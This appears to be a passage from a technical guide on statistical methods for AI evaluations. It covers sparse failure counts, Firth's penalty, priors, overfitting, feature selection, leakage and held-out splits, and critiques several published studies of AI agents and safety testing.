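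Broadwater then sampled up to 100 responses to each prompt. Some prompts that had looked safe failed intermittently, even at temperature zero, the setting that makes an AI model's output least random. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 samples. The failure rates of some AI models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two.

This is good evidence that three samples cannot show that a prompt is safe. An AI model that fails on a prompt 5% of the time will pass all three samples 86% of the time. Broadwater's further claim, that shallow testing systematically underestimates the failure rate, doesn't follow. If samples are independent, the measured average failure rate is correct in expectation with any number of samples per prompt. More samples increase only the chance of seeing at least one failure and the precision of each prompt's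 estimate.

Suppose an AI model fails 20% of the time on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the others. Its average failure rate is 2%, and testing each prompt 3 times or 20 times will give that figure on average. But with 3 samples, an evaluator has about a 50% chance of missing each risky prompt, compared with about 1% with 20. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually test more prompts to estimate the average rate, but take more samples of each prompt to find the ones that need fixing.

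### Separation

Zero counts cause a different problem in a regression. Suppose that five of the invented AI models come from developer C and have no failures in 200 runs, while the other developers' models have 60 in 1,000. The probability of 200 runs without a failure is 13% if the predicted failure rate for developer C is 1%, 82% if it is 0.1%, and 98% if it is 0.01%. Lowering the predicted rate always raises the likelihood, so the maximum-likelihood coefficient for developer C goes to minus infinity.

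Separation occurs when a feature, or a combination of features, perfectly predicts the outcome in all or part of the data. Model-fitting software usually stops after a fixed number of steps, or when the improvements become tiny, and reports a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error. The coefficient is arbitrary because it depends on when the software stops. In one scenario simulated by van Smeden and colleagues, the true coefficient was 1.39, and the average error ranged from 0.86 to 41 depending only on the stopping rules.

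An infinite coefficient is not strong evidence of an effect. Five AI models picked at random would have about a 30% chance of including none of the six that fail, so developer C's five models may all have passed by chance.

Dropping the developer feature would let the software run without problems but would discard the clearest pattern in the data. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for extreme coefficients to the likelihood.

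### Firth's penalty

Firth's method maximises

log-likelihood + ½ ln |*I*(β)|

*I*(β) is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. Its determinant shrinks toward zero as predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the penalty keeps the coefficients finite. With a single yes-or-no feature, the method amounts to adding half a failure and half a non-failure to each group. Developer C's odds of failure become 0.5/200.5 and the other developers' odds become 60.5/940.5, which gives an odds ratio of 0.04 instead of zero.

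The method also corrects the tendency of small samples to exaggerate coefficients. In the scenarios where maximum likelihood overstated coefficients by 8.4% on average, Firth's method overstated them by 0.4%. Van Smeden and colleagues combined it with profile-likelihood intervals, which had close to the intended coverage. These intervals can be asymmetric, which suits a coefficient like developer C's better than a symmetric interval would, because the data rule out a large positive effect but barely limit how negative it could be.

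Firth's method does not require the analyst to judge which effects are plausible, but it assumes that the equation is correct and the runs are independent, so it does not correct for clustering. If the analyst counts AI models instead of runs, none of developer C's five models ever fails, compared with six of the other 25, and the same method gives an odds ratio of 0.27. This effect is much weaker than 0.04 and is a better summary of the evidence about developers.

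The method also pulls predictions towards 50%. With 2 failures in 1,000 runs and no features, it estimates a failure rate of 2.5/1,001, or 0.25%, which is a quarter higher than the observed 0.2%. An analyst who needs accurate probabilities can keep the other coefficients and re-estimate the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood.

### Weakly informative priors

A Bayesian analyst can instead give each coefficient a prior distribution that makes very large effects unlikely but still allows a wide range. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 2.5 on the log-odds scale, 95% of the prior probability lies between odds ratios of 1/134 and 134. With a standard deviation of 1, the range is 1/7 to 7. The table shows how the choice of prior affects the estimate for developer C. The calculations assume that the runs are independent, and the Bayesian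 estimate is the most probable value.

| Method (invented data) | Odds ratio for developer C |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 |
| Firth's method | 0.04 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 0.15 |

The two priors give estimates that differ by almost a factor of four, because 200 runs without a failure are too few to distinguish a very low failure rate from an even lower one. The data limit how high the rate could be, but how low the estimate goes depends mostly on the prior. An analyst should therefore report the raw counts and the results under at least two reasonable priors.

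Priors centred on zero also make real effects look smaller, which could hide a dangerous setup that has only a few runs. Their strength also depends on how the features are coded. Coding the notice as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 halves its coefficient, so the same prior allows larger effects. The intercept needs separate thought, since a tight prior around log-odds of zero would imply a failure rate near 50%.

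### Two studies of novices using AI

Two 2026 studies of whether AI helps novices with biology had sparse yes-or-no outcomes. Each outcome describes a person's work, not an AI model's run, but the statistical problem is the same.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it on the core sequence of three tasks. Only 5 of 76 people (6.6%) succeeded without AI, and 4 of 77 (5.2%) succeeded with it.

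Before they learned who was in which group, the researchers replaced their planned test, which used a normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test. By this test, chance alone would put at least four of the nine successes in the AI group 76% of the time. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The result is much too uncertain to show that AI made no difference.

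The researchers then used partial pooling to combine evidence from all five tasks, with a random effect for each participant's skill. This changed the estimated risk ratio for the core sequence from 0.79 to 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical new task, the estimate was 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Much of the information came from easier tasks such as cell culture, where 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree across tasks, but the data are only a weak test of that assumption. In cross-validation, the pooled statistical model scored only slightly better than one with a separate effect for each task (−309.0 against −310.8). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the estimate of 1.42 is best treated as a hypothesis.

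Another analysis worked around the small number of successes by recording the furthest step each person reached. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Recording partial progress is often easier than collecting enough complete successes, though people can get further without finishing.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and found a much larger benefit. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high.

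Sparse data mainly affected their analysis of behaviours in participants' written responses, such as expressing frustration or correcting an error. They excluded questions with fewer than 10 responses or fewer than 5 contributors, then checked for separation by seeing whether all the responses to a question in one condition had the same code. If they did, they switched to logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. Checking in advance is good practice because software doesn't always warn about separation.

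However, some of the resulting estimates are hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access raised the share of responses expressing gratitude by 45 percentage points, with an interval from 4 to 79. Yet their descriptive figures show that only about 10% of participants with AI access ever expressed gratitude. The ridge penalty may be part of the reason. Their equation has no intercept and gives each combination of condition and benchmark its own coefficient, so shrinking the coefficients towards zero moves the predicted rates towards 50%. For rare behaviours, it is safer to leave the intercept unpenalised and shrink only the differences between groups.

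## Overfitting and the choice of features

A dataset with few failures or few AI models is enough to estimate only a handful of coefficients reliably. Evaluators usually have many more candidate features, such as release date, size, capability scores, scaffold and prompt wording, plus the interactions between them. Adding a feature never worsens a statistical model's fit to its training data, but it can easily worsen predictions for new runs. This problem, called overfitting, arises because the extra coefficients capture chance patterns that don't recur.

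### Training data and new data

Maximum likelihood can always give a new feature a coefficient of zero, so an extra feature can't lower the log-likelihood on the training data. In a large sample, a useless feature raises it by half a unit on average. On a new sample of the same size, the same coefficient lowers the log-likelihood by about half a unit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this gap by charging one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter:

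AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × log-likelihood

A lower AIC is better. In the invented data, adding the oversight notice as a feature raises the log-likelihood by 3.6 and uses one more parameter, so AIC falls by about 5.

Useless features increase prediction error far more in small samples. In a separate invented example, a linear regression predicts a benchmark score for 30 AI models. One feature explains 20% of the variance in scores, and the others are random numbers. The table gives the expected squared error, assuming that the scores have a variance of 1 and the features are independent and normally distributed.

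| Features in the regression | Error on the 30 AI models used for fitting | Error on new AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None (predict the average) | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| The useful one | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| The useful one and 4 random ones | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| The useful one and 9 random ones | 0.51 | 1.29 |
| The useful one and 19 random ones | 0.24 | 2.89 |

Adding four random features to the useful one cancels nearly all of its benefit. With 19 random features, the regression fits the data it was fitted to best, but its error on new AI models is almost three times as large as the error from predicting the average.

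### Optimism and the bootstrap correction

Apparent performance is performance on the data used for fitting. Optimism is the difference between apparent performance and the performance to expect on new cases from the same population. The biostatistician Frank Harrell popularised a bootstrap method for estimating it:

1. Fit the statistical model to all the data, including any selection of features, and measure its apparent performance, for example its AUROC.
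2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size, with replacement.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on the bootstrap sample, again including the selection of features, and measure AUROC on that sample.
4. Apply the bootstrap fit, unchanged, to the original data and measure AUROC there.
5. Subtract the AUROC on the original data from the AUROC on the bootstrap sample.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few hundred times, average the differences, and subtract this average from the apparent AUROC.

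Suppose the apparent AUROC is 0.80, and the bootstrap fits average 0.83 on their own samples but 0.76 on the original data. The estimated optimism is 0.07 and the corrected AUROC is 0.73.

The same steps work for the calibration slope, which is always 1 for an ordinary logistic regression on its own training data. If the bootstrap fits have an average slope of 0.8 on the original data, the analyst can multiply all the coefficients by 0.8 and re-estimate the intercept.

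The correction accounts only for what the analyst repeats in step 3. If someone looked at plots and discarded ten features by hand before starting, the bootstrap can't account for that choice. The correction also tends to be too small when there are many features and few events, because each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original rows, so each model is tested partly on rows it was fitted to.

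The analyst also has to resample the right units. A regression with a separate intercept for each of the 30 invented AI models can't predict results for a 31st, but resampling individual runs wouldn't reveal this, because all 30 would appear in every sample.

### Correlated features

Newer AI models tend to be more capable and, within a family, larger ones do too. Statisticians call such overlap between features collinearity, and they measure it with the variance inflation factor (VIF):

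VIF = 1/(1 − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. If capability and release date are the only features and have a correlation of 0.95, both have a VIF of about 10, so their standard errors are about three times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated.

A feature can be collinear with its own square. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) used a capability score and its square to predict how well AI agents perform alone and in teams. The scores ran from 42 to 71, and over that range the square rises almost linearly with the score, so the variance inflation factor (VIF) was 200. Subtracting the average score before squaring reduced the VIF to 1.1.

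Recoding solved that problem, but it can't separate the effect of capability from that of release date when few AI models are old and strong or new and weak. Random assignment avoids this kind of correlation, but only for setup features.

### Ways of choosing features

The safest method is to choose features from prior knowledge, before looking at the outcomes. For example, the analyst can decide that capability matters more directly than release date or size, and leave the other two out. Feature selection then does not bias the estimates, although the choice may be wrong.

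Statisticians disagree about whether to use the data to select features. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a protocol for a simulation study, describes one camp that warns against data-driven selection in general and another that accepts it in large samples if the analyst also checks its stability. A review by Heinze and colleagues takes a middle position, with advice that depends on the number of events per variable. They start selection from a carefully designed "global" equation that contains every feature relevant to the question. The invented data include only six failing AI models, so there is little reason to use them to select model features.

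**Univariable screening** tests each feature on its own and keeps those with small *p*-values, so it ignores how the features work together. It would probably keep all of capability, size and release date, although they carry much the same information. It can also drop a useful feature. If evaluators mostly use high reasoning effort on hard tasks, effort may show no association with success until the regression also includes difficulty.

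**Stepwise selection** changes the model one feature at a time. Forward selection adds the feature that helps most, and backward elimination removes the one that helps least, until a stopping rule based on significance or AIC is met. When two features are nearly interchangeable, the one with the slightly stronger association in the sample stays, and replacing a few runs could reverse the choice. Some analysts also keep any feature whose removal noticeably changes another coefficient. *Augmented Backward Elimination* (Dunkler, Plischke and colleagues, 2014) shows that this rule adds nothing to selection by significance if a significance test is used to judge whether the change is noticeable.

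Penalised regression fits all the features at once but subtracts a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood:

- ridge: log-likelihood − *λ* Σ *β*²
- lasso: log-likelihood − *λ* Σ |*β*|
- elastic net: log-likelihood − *λ* [*α* Σ |*β*| + (1 − *α*) Σ *β*²]

The analyst usually standardises the features and picks the penalty strength *λ* by cross-validation. This fits the model on part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest, then repeats with a different part held out. **Ridge** gives the same coefficients as a normal prior centred on zero and keeps every feature. The **lasso** sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so it also selects features. The **elastic net** mixes the two penalties in a proportion set by *α*.

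Ridge, the lasso and the elastic net treat correlated features differently. Suppose capability and release date are identical after standardising, and their coefficients must add up to 1. Ridge splits the effect equally because its penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients, is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 if one feature gets the whole effect. The lasso penalty is 1 for every split in which neither coefficient is negative, so it doesn't favour any of them. With real features that are almost identical, the lasso tends to keep whichever fits this sample slightly better and drop the other, so a zero coefficient is poor evidence that a feature doesn't matter. The elastic net usually keeps both with similar coefficients. Ridge or the elastic net is therefore a more sensible default for predicting results from correlated model features.

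**Stability selection** repeats a selection method on many random subsets of the data and keeps the features it selects often. *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* fitted 200 lasso-penalised logistic regressions, each to a random 75% of the data, and kept features selected in at least 150 of them. Clinicians then reviewed the list. Stability selection guards against features that are selected only because of a few rows, but it can drop useful features that are collinear. If the lasso selects capability in half the subsets and release date in the other half, both miss the 75% threshold, even though every regression includes one of them.

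Benchmark developers face a similar problem when they want to estimate an AI model's full score from a few questions. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat each question as a feature and each previously tested AI model as a row. Their selection rule, minimum redundancy maximum relevance, starts with the question whose results are most informative about the overall score, then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of relevance to overlap with those already chosen. A version of ridge regression that accounts for pairs of questions then predicts the full score. With 30 AI models to learn from and 5% of the questions, this method predicted scores more accurately than earlier methods built on clustering or item response theory. Using ridge regression for the prediction step also improved those earlier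 methods. The selection rule performed poorly when there were very few AI models to learn from.

### Why *p*-values are too small after selection

An ordinary *p*-value for a coefficient is calculated as if the analyst would have tested that coefficient whatever the data looked like. If the analyst instead keeps the strongest of ten independent, useless features, there is a 40% chance that its *p*-value is below 0.05.

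Selection also exaggerates real effects. A feature whose true coefficient equals one standard error reaches significance in the right direction in about 17% of samples, and in those samples its estimated coefficient averages 2.5 times the true value. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because the software calculates it as if the discarded features had never been candidates. If capability was selected over release date by a small margin, the output doesn't reflect the uncertainty about which of them belongs in the equation.

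One remedy is to report the regression with all the candidate features, whatever their *p*-values. Another is to choose features on one set of AI models and test them on a different set, but with only 30 models, this leaves few for each step.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when information from the held-out data influences the fitting. The most common form is selecting features on the whole data set and then cross-validating only the final regression.

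Choosing a feature using all the data before cross-validation can make a useless feature look predictive. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 yes-or-no model features, each of which splits the 30 AI models in the invented data at random into two groups of 15. None of the features has anything to do with failure, but by luck about 17 of them will put all six failing AI models in the same group. If the analyst picks one of those 17 and then runs a cross-validation, the failing AI models in the training data will always be in the same group as those held out, so the feature will seem to predict new failures, with an AUROC of about 0.81. If the analyst instead picked a feature in each round using only that round's training data, the AUROC would be about 0.5.

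Every step that uses the outcomes has to go inside the cross-validation loop, including the choice of *λ*, which needs a second cross-validation within each training set. Features built from outcomes need particular care. An AI model's average pass rate is a natural measure of its ability, but if the average includes held-out runs, the feature contains some of the results that the regression is meant to predict.

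### The agent-scaling study

Kim and colleagues' study is the clearest published example of these problems in AI evaluation. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator that hands out the work, a decentralised team debates, and a hybrid team does both. A version revised in 2026 covers 260 configurations across nine AI models and six benchmarks. Each row of the data is a configuration's success rate on 20 to 100 tasks, so the researchers used linear regression on rates instead of logistic regression on single runs. Their regression gives a rate from 20 tasks the same weight as one from 100.

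The full equation has 20 parameters, including capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate (the baseline), five measures of how the teams coordinate, and nine interactions. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation to compare the full equation with simpler versions.

| Parameters | R² on the training data | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
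| 20 | 0.463 | 0.373 (±0.170) |

Adding sixteen parameters raised R² by 0.058 on the training data but by only 0.013 on held-out configurations. The held-out gain is much smaller than the variation between folds. The version with the lowest AIC had ten parameters.

The coordination measures added little, which is unsurprising because Kim and colleagues calculated them once for each arrangement and used the same values on every benchmark. Four yes-or-no columns are enough to tell five arrangements apart, so the main effects of the five coordination measures and the number of agents can't all be estimated separately. The measures can contribute only through their interactions, such as efficiency multiplied by the number of tools.

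A better measure of capability seemed to help more than the 16 extra parameters. When the researchers replaced a general intelligence index with each AI model's average single-agent success on the six benchmarks, cross-validated R² rose from 0.373 to 0.413. Some of that gain may be leakage, since the average includes results from the table that the regression predicts.

The original 2025 version had 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and its results looked much stronger than those from after two more benchmarks were added. Its R² was 0.589 on the training data and 0.513 in cross-validation, and the researchers took the modest gap as a sign that the model, with 20 parameters, was not overfitting.

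| | 180 configurations, four benchmarks | 260 configurations, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Capability squared | 0.256 (*p* = 0.010) | 0.000 (*p* = 0.977) |
| Efficiency × tools | −0.330 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.096 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Overhead × tools | −0.141 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.033 (*p* = 0.211) |
| Error amplification × tools | −0.097 (*p* = 0.007) | 0.022 (*p* = 0.332) |
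| Baseline × number of agents | −0.408 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.236 (*p* = 0.004) |

Cross-validation did not reveal the overfitting because it held out random configurations. Every training set contained all four benchmarks, so the equation could fit their peculiarities and still do well on the held-out rows. Leaving out whole benchmarks is a harder test. The 2025 version reported an R² of 0.89 on this test, which is hard to believe because the same equation reached only 0.513 on benchmarks in its training data. The revised version gives no figure for the test and acknowledges that the equation has limited ability to predict absolute success rates on a new benchmark.

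The number of tools takes only six values, one for each benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways. Clustering by benchmark raises the *p*-value for tools from below 0.001 to 0.172, and for efficiency × tools from 0.002 to 0.205. With only six clusters, even these *p*-values may be too low, although Kim and colleagues describe them as conservative.

The study's best-known result is a rule that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The researchers call this saturation their most robust finding and cite a clustered *p*-value of 0.004. That value is for the single-agent baseline alone, and mostly reflects higher success rates where a single agent already does well. Saturation depends on the interaction between the baseline and the number of agents, which has a clustered *p*-value of 0.105. The threshold is the ratio of two coefficients,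 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline. The 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would allow a threshold from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

Kim and colleagues also report that the equation picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for a random choice and 54% for a regression on capability alone. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule that picks whatever worked best on the same benchmark in the training data. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark, every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent on average, so this rule would choose a single agent without needing an equation with 20 parameters. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, present the 87%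 as accuracy on "unseen tasks", but the revised paper describes it as a result within benchmarks already in the training data.

For each of three newer AI models, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did. Its predictions for the 15 combinations of AI model and arrangement were off by 7.7 percentage points on average. A prediction of 42%, their actual average, for every combination would have been off by 4.6 points. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but the comparison shows that the equation was no help in predicting which of the 15 would do better.

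Yang and Shi (2026) have since tested the 45% rule independently in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, a preregistered comparison of single agents and centralised teams in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. The teams did worse by 28 points on average (95% interval 12 to 44). The rule predicted that teams would do better in two pairings of AI model and subject area, but they did worse in both, by 13 and 22 points. Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in the test, which is that the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the tools. The test also covers only one kind of team.

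Yang and Shi also point out a problem with comparing a team's gain with the single agent's own score. An agent that scores low partly through bad luck will tend to lose to a team regardless of how good the team is, so gains will appear to shrink as single-agent scores rise, even if capability has no effect. This problem could have affected Kim and colleagues' main validation, because each score came from only 20 tasks. In that validation, the rule predicted the direction of the gain in 15 of 16 pairings of AI model and benchmark. They also took the best of four teams in each pairing, which favours teams further. The four-parameter equation would have supported nearly the same predictions as the full one, and the extra terms are best treated as hypotheses to test in experiments that vary tools and coordination within a benchmark.

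### Ranking prompts with over 1,000 features

Predictions made from many features can still be useful. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) used over 1,000 features to decide which safety prompts deserve more testing. They gave 5,694 prompts from AIR-BENCH to two small AI models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five responses to each. Most prompts produced no failure, but in a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 16.0% of these apparently safe prompts failed at least once with Qwen and 3.8% with Gemma.

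The researchers tried to predict these hidden failures using only the five-response results. They mainly used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The features were the 1,024 numbers in each prompt's embedding and 35 simple properties of the text, such as length and readability. Larger feature sets added benchmark labels and measures of how each prompt relates to its neighbours. The table shows lift, which is the hidden-failure rate among the 10% of prompts ranked riskiest divided by the rate among all the apparently safe prompts.

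| Ranking method | Features | Lift, Qwen | Lift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, embeddings and text | 1,059 | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, everything | 1,819 | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| XGBoost, embeddings only | 1,024 | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| XGBoost, text properties only | 35 | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| XGBoost, benchmark labels only | 694 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Logistic regression, embeddings and text | 1,059 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
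| Average similarity to the five most similar failing prompts | 1 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Longest prompts first | 1 | 0.82 | 1.64 |

For Qwen, 35 text properties predict almost as well as 1,819 features, and so does a single measure of similarity to prompts that have already failed. Logistic regression does much worse than XGBoost with the same 1,059 features. This is probably partly due to overfitting, because the researchers fixed the strength of the regression's ridge penalty in advance instead of tuning it. The prediction may also require more flexible relationships between features.

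Gemma's results are harder to interpret because only 84 prompts produced a failure in the five-response run, fewer than one for every 12 features. The 561 prompts ranked riskiest included 44 hidden failures with the full feature set and 40 with the 1,059-feature set. A difference of four prompts does not justify using 760 extra features, especially since the 95% interval for the smaller set's lift is 1.34 to 2.36.

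The study carefully guards against leakage by keeping prompts with the same intent in the same fold and leaving the 150-response results out of the fitting. The measures of how prompts relate to one another do use the text of held-out prompts, though not their outcomes. That is reasonable for ranking a fixed collection, but those features might work less well on prompts written later. The main 1,059 features avoid this problem because each prompt's values depend only on its own text. Grouping by intent may also explain why the benchmark labels did poorly with Qwen. If an intent appears only in the held-out fold, its column is zero throughout the training data, so XGBoost can learn nothing from it.

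Choosing which result to put first after seeing the outcomes can also inflate that result. Broadwater and Broadwater compared 17 ranking methods on the same 150-response outcomes, and the feature set they present most prominently had the highest lift for Qwen. They say they cannot establish from their records that they chose it before seeing those outcomes, and they treat the comparison of feature sets as exploratory. The lift of 2.54 is therefore probably a little too high, but it is unlikely to be far off, because several quite different methods reached 2.3 to 2.5.

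A much smaller test on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, produced a lift of 4.98 in one condition, but this came from finding one of only two hidden failures. On AIR-BENCH, testing the 10% of apparently safe prompts ranked riskiest found about 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. An evaluator who can do only that much extra testing should use the ranking, but most hidden failures were among prompts with lower scores, so a low score does not show that a prompt is safe.

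## Prediction for new tasks, AI models and benchmarks

A test on held-out data shows only how well a statistical model predicts the kind of case that the analyst held out. A statistical model that accurately predicts further runs of AI models already in its training data may still predict poorly for a new AI model. The table lists the main kinds of new case, roughly from easiest to hardest to predict.

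| What is new | What the analyst holds out | What the training data still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Random rows | Other runs of the same AI model on the same task |
| Combinations of known parts | Certain pairings of AI model and scaffold | Each part, paired with something else |
| Tasks | All runs on certain tasks | The same AI models on similar tasks |
| AI models | All runs of certain AI models | Other AI models from the same developers |
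| Developers | All AI models from certain developers | Other developers' AI models from the same period |
| Benchmarks | All tasks in certain benchmarks | The same AI models on other kinds of task |
| Later dates | Everything after a cut-off date | Only older AI models, often with older scaffolds and tasks |

The order is approximate, since a minor update to a known AI model may be easier to predict than an unusual task. Several kinds of novelty often occur together. The analyst should hold out whatever will be new when someone uses the predictions.

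### Why random splits are too easy

A random split of rows puts runs of the same AI model in both the training data and the held-out data. Suppose an analyst holds out a random fifth of the 1,200 runs in the invented data and predicts each one from its AI model's failure rate in the other four fifths. Each of the six failing AI models has about 32 runs in the training data, including about eight failures, so the six are easy to identify. Repeating this for every fifth gives an AUROC of about 0.9 and a Brier score of about 0.040, against 0.0475 for a constant prediction. This skill does not carry over to a 31st AI model, because the training data has no runs from which to calculate its failure rate.

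Holding out one whole AI model at a time gives a more realistic result. The prediction is then the average failure rate of the other 29 models, and the Brier score is 0.048, slightly worse than that of a constant prediction.

AUROC can be misleading in this design when it is calculated across all runs. Leaving out an AI model with failures leaves 50 failures in 1,160 runs (4.3%), while leaving out one of the others leaves 60 (5.2%). With these rates as the predictions, every failure gets a lower prediction than most of the non-failures. AUROC across all 1,200 runs is therefore 0.08, although the predictions contain no useful information. Within each AI model with failures, AUROC is 0.5, the correct value for uninformative predictions.

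*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that random splits can overstate how well older language-processing systems perform on new data. On one task, the language model BERT made 80% fewer errors than a random baseline when the test sentences came from a random split, but only 45% fewer on new sentences from the same domain. In four of the seven tasks, even an adversarial split, designed to be hard, gave more optimistic results than new data did. The most convincing test of a predictor therefore uses results collected after the analyst has finished fitting it.

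### Agent Psychometrics

The clearest comparison of several kinds of novelty comes from coding agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used public results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests whether agents can make software run faster. They extended the Rasch model by splitting an agent's ability into two parts:

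log-odds of success = *θ*ₘ + *θ*ₛ − *b*ⱼ

Here *θ*ₘ is the ability of the AI model, *θ*ₛ is the ability of the scaffold and *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of the task. If the AI model has an ability of 1.5, the scaffold has an ability of 0.5 and the task has a difficulty of 1, the log-odds of success are 1 and the chance of success is 73%. A scaffold with an ability of −0.5 would lower the chance to 50%. Separating the two abilities also helps to link benchmarks, because the same complete agent rarely appears on different leaderboards, but the same AI model or scaffold often does.

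The researchers used two sets of features to predict the difficulty of tasks that no agent had attempted. The first was 15 ratings by AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded properties such as the specialist knowledge required and the complexity of the reference solution, while GPT-5.4 explored the code and graded properties such as how many files a fix would probably change. The second was an embedding of the task and its reference solution. The researchers fitted a ridge regression to relate these features to difficulties estimated from agents' results.

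The table gives the AUROC of the best feature-based prediction in each test. The oracle is an IRT model fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones, so nobody could match it in practice. The last column shows how much of the gap between the baseline and the oracle the predictions closed.

| Held-out cases | Baseline | Prediction | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations, SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 | 80% |
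| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 | 54% |
| GSO as an unseen benchmark | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 | 39% |
| SWE-bench Pro as an unseen benchmark | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 | 37% |

When the researchers instead held out random results from SWE-bench Verified, AUROC was 0.939, which is far too high an estimate for predictions on new tasks.

The baselines differ between rows because different information is available. For new combinations, the baseline is each task's average success rate among other agents. For new tasks, it is each agent's average success rate, so its AUROC of 0.718 comes entirely from differences in average success between agents. On this benchmark, knowing the task seems to be more useful for prediction than knowing the agent, which explains why new combinations are easier to predict than new tasks.

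Features that help with new tasks don't always help with new benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, adding embeddings to the ratings made almost no difference. When SWE-bench Pro was the unseen benchmark, adding embeddings lowered AUROC from 0.696 to 0.674, with a similar drop on GSO. Predictions from ADeLe's demand ratings also worsened less on new benchmarks than predictions from embeddings did.

The predictions for new tasks use information that probably only a benchmark's designer has, such as the reference solution. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Verified, ratings of the problem statement alone gave an AUROC of 0.786. Adding the state of the code raised it to 0.797, and adding the tests and the reference solution raised it to 0.845. A manager deciding whether to give an agent an unsolved problem has no reference solution, so an AUROC just below 0.8 is a more realistic expectation.

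The intervals for new tasks are also much too narrow. Ge and colleagues report that features improved AUROC on SWE-bench Verified by 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.122 to 0.124. But they calculated this interval by resampling 20 random splits of the same tasks into folds, so it doesn't account for how much the result could change with other tasks. For the unseen benchmarks, they resampled tasks, and the interval for the improvement on GSO is from 0.040 to 0.166.

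There is also mild leakage from the test data, because the researchers chose the best of 17 embedding models by its performance on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, and chose the 15 ratings using a different random split of the tasks they later tested on. Neither choice undermines the main result, since even the worst of the 17 models scored 0.791, well above the baseline.

### What the equation cannot predict

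The equation cannot predict results for a new AI model or scaffold because it represents each one by a label with its own coefficient, and a label absent from the training data has no coefficient. A capability score or release date would at least give a starting estimate. Ge and colleagues also exclude agents that use several AI models or don't disclose which one they use.

The equation assumes that a scaffold changes the log-odds by the same amount for every AI model. This assumption worked well on random held-out results, where giving each combination of AI model and scaffold its own ability improved AUROC by at most 0.005. But SWE-bench Pro and GSO test every AI model with the same scaffold, so only the other two benchmarks can show whether some AI models suit some scaffolds better. The researchers warn that the assumption may fail as developers train more AI models alongside specialised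 scaffolds.

Ge and colleagues evaluate the predictions mainly by AUROC, so anyone using them to estimate a pass rate on an unseen benchmark would need to check their calibration separately.

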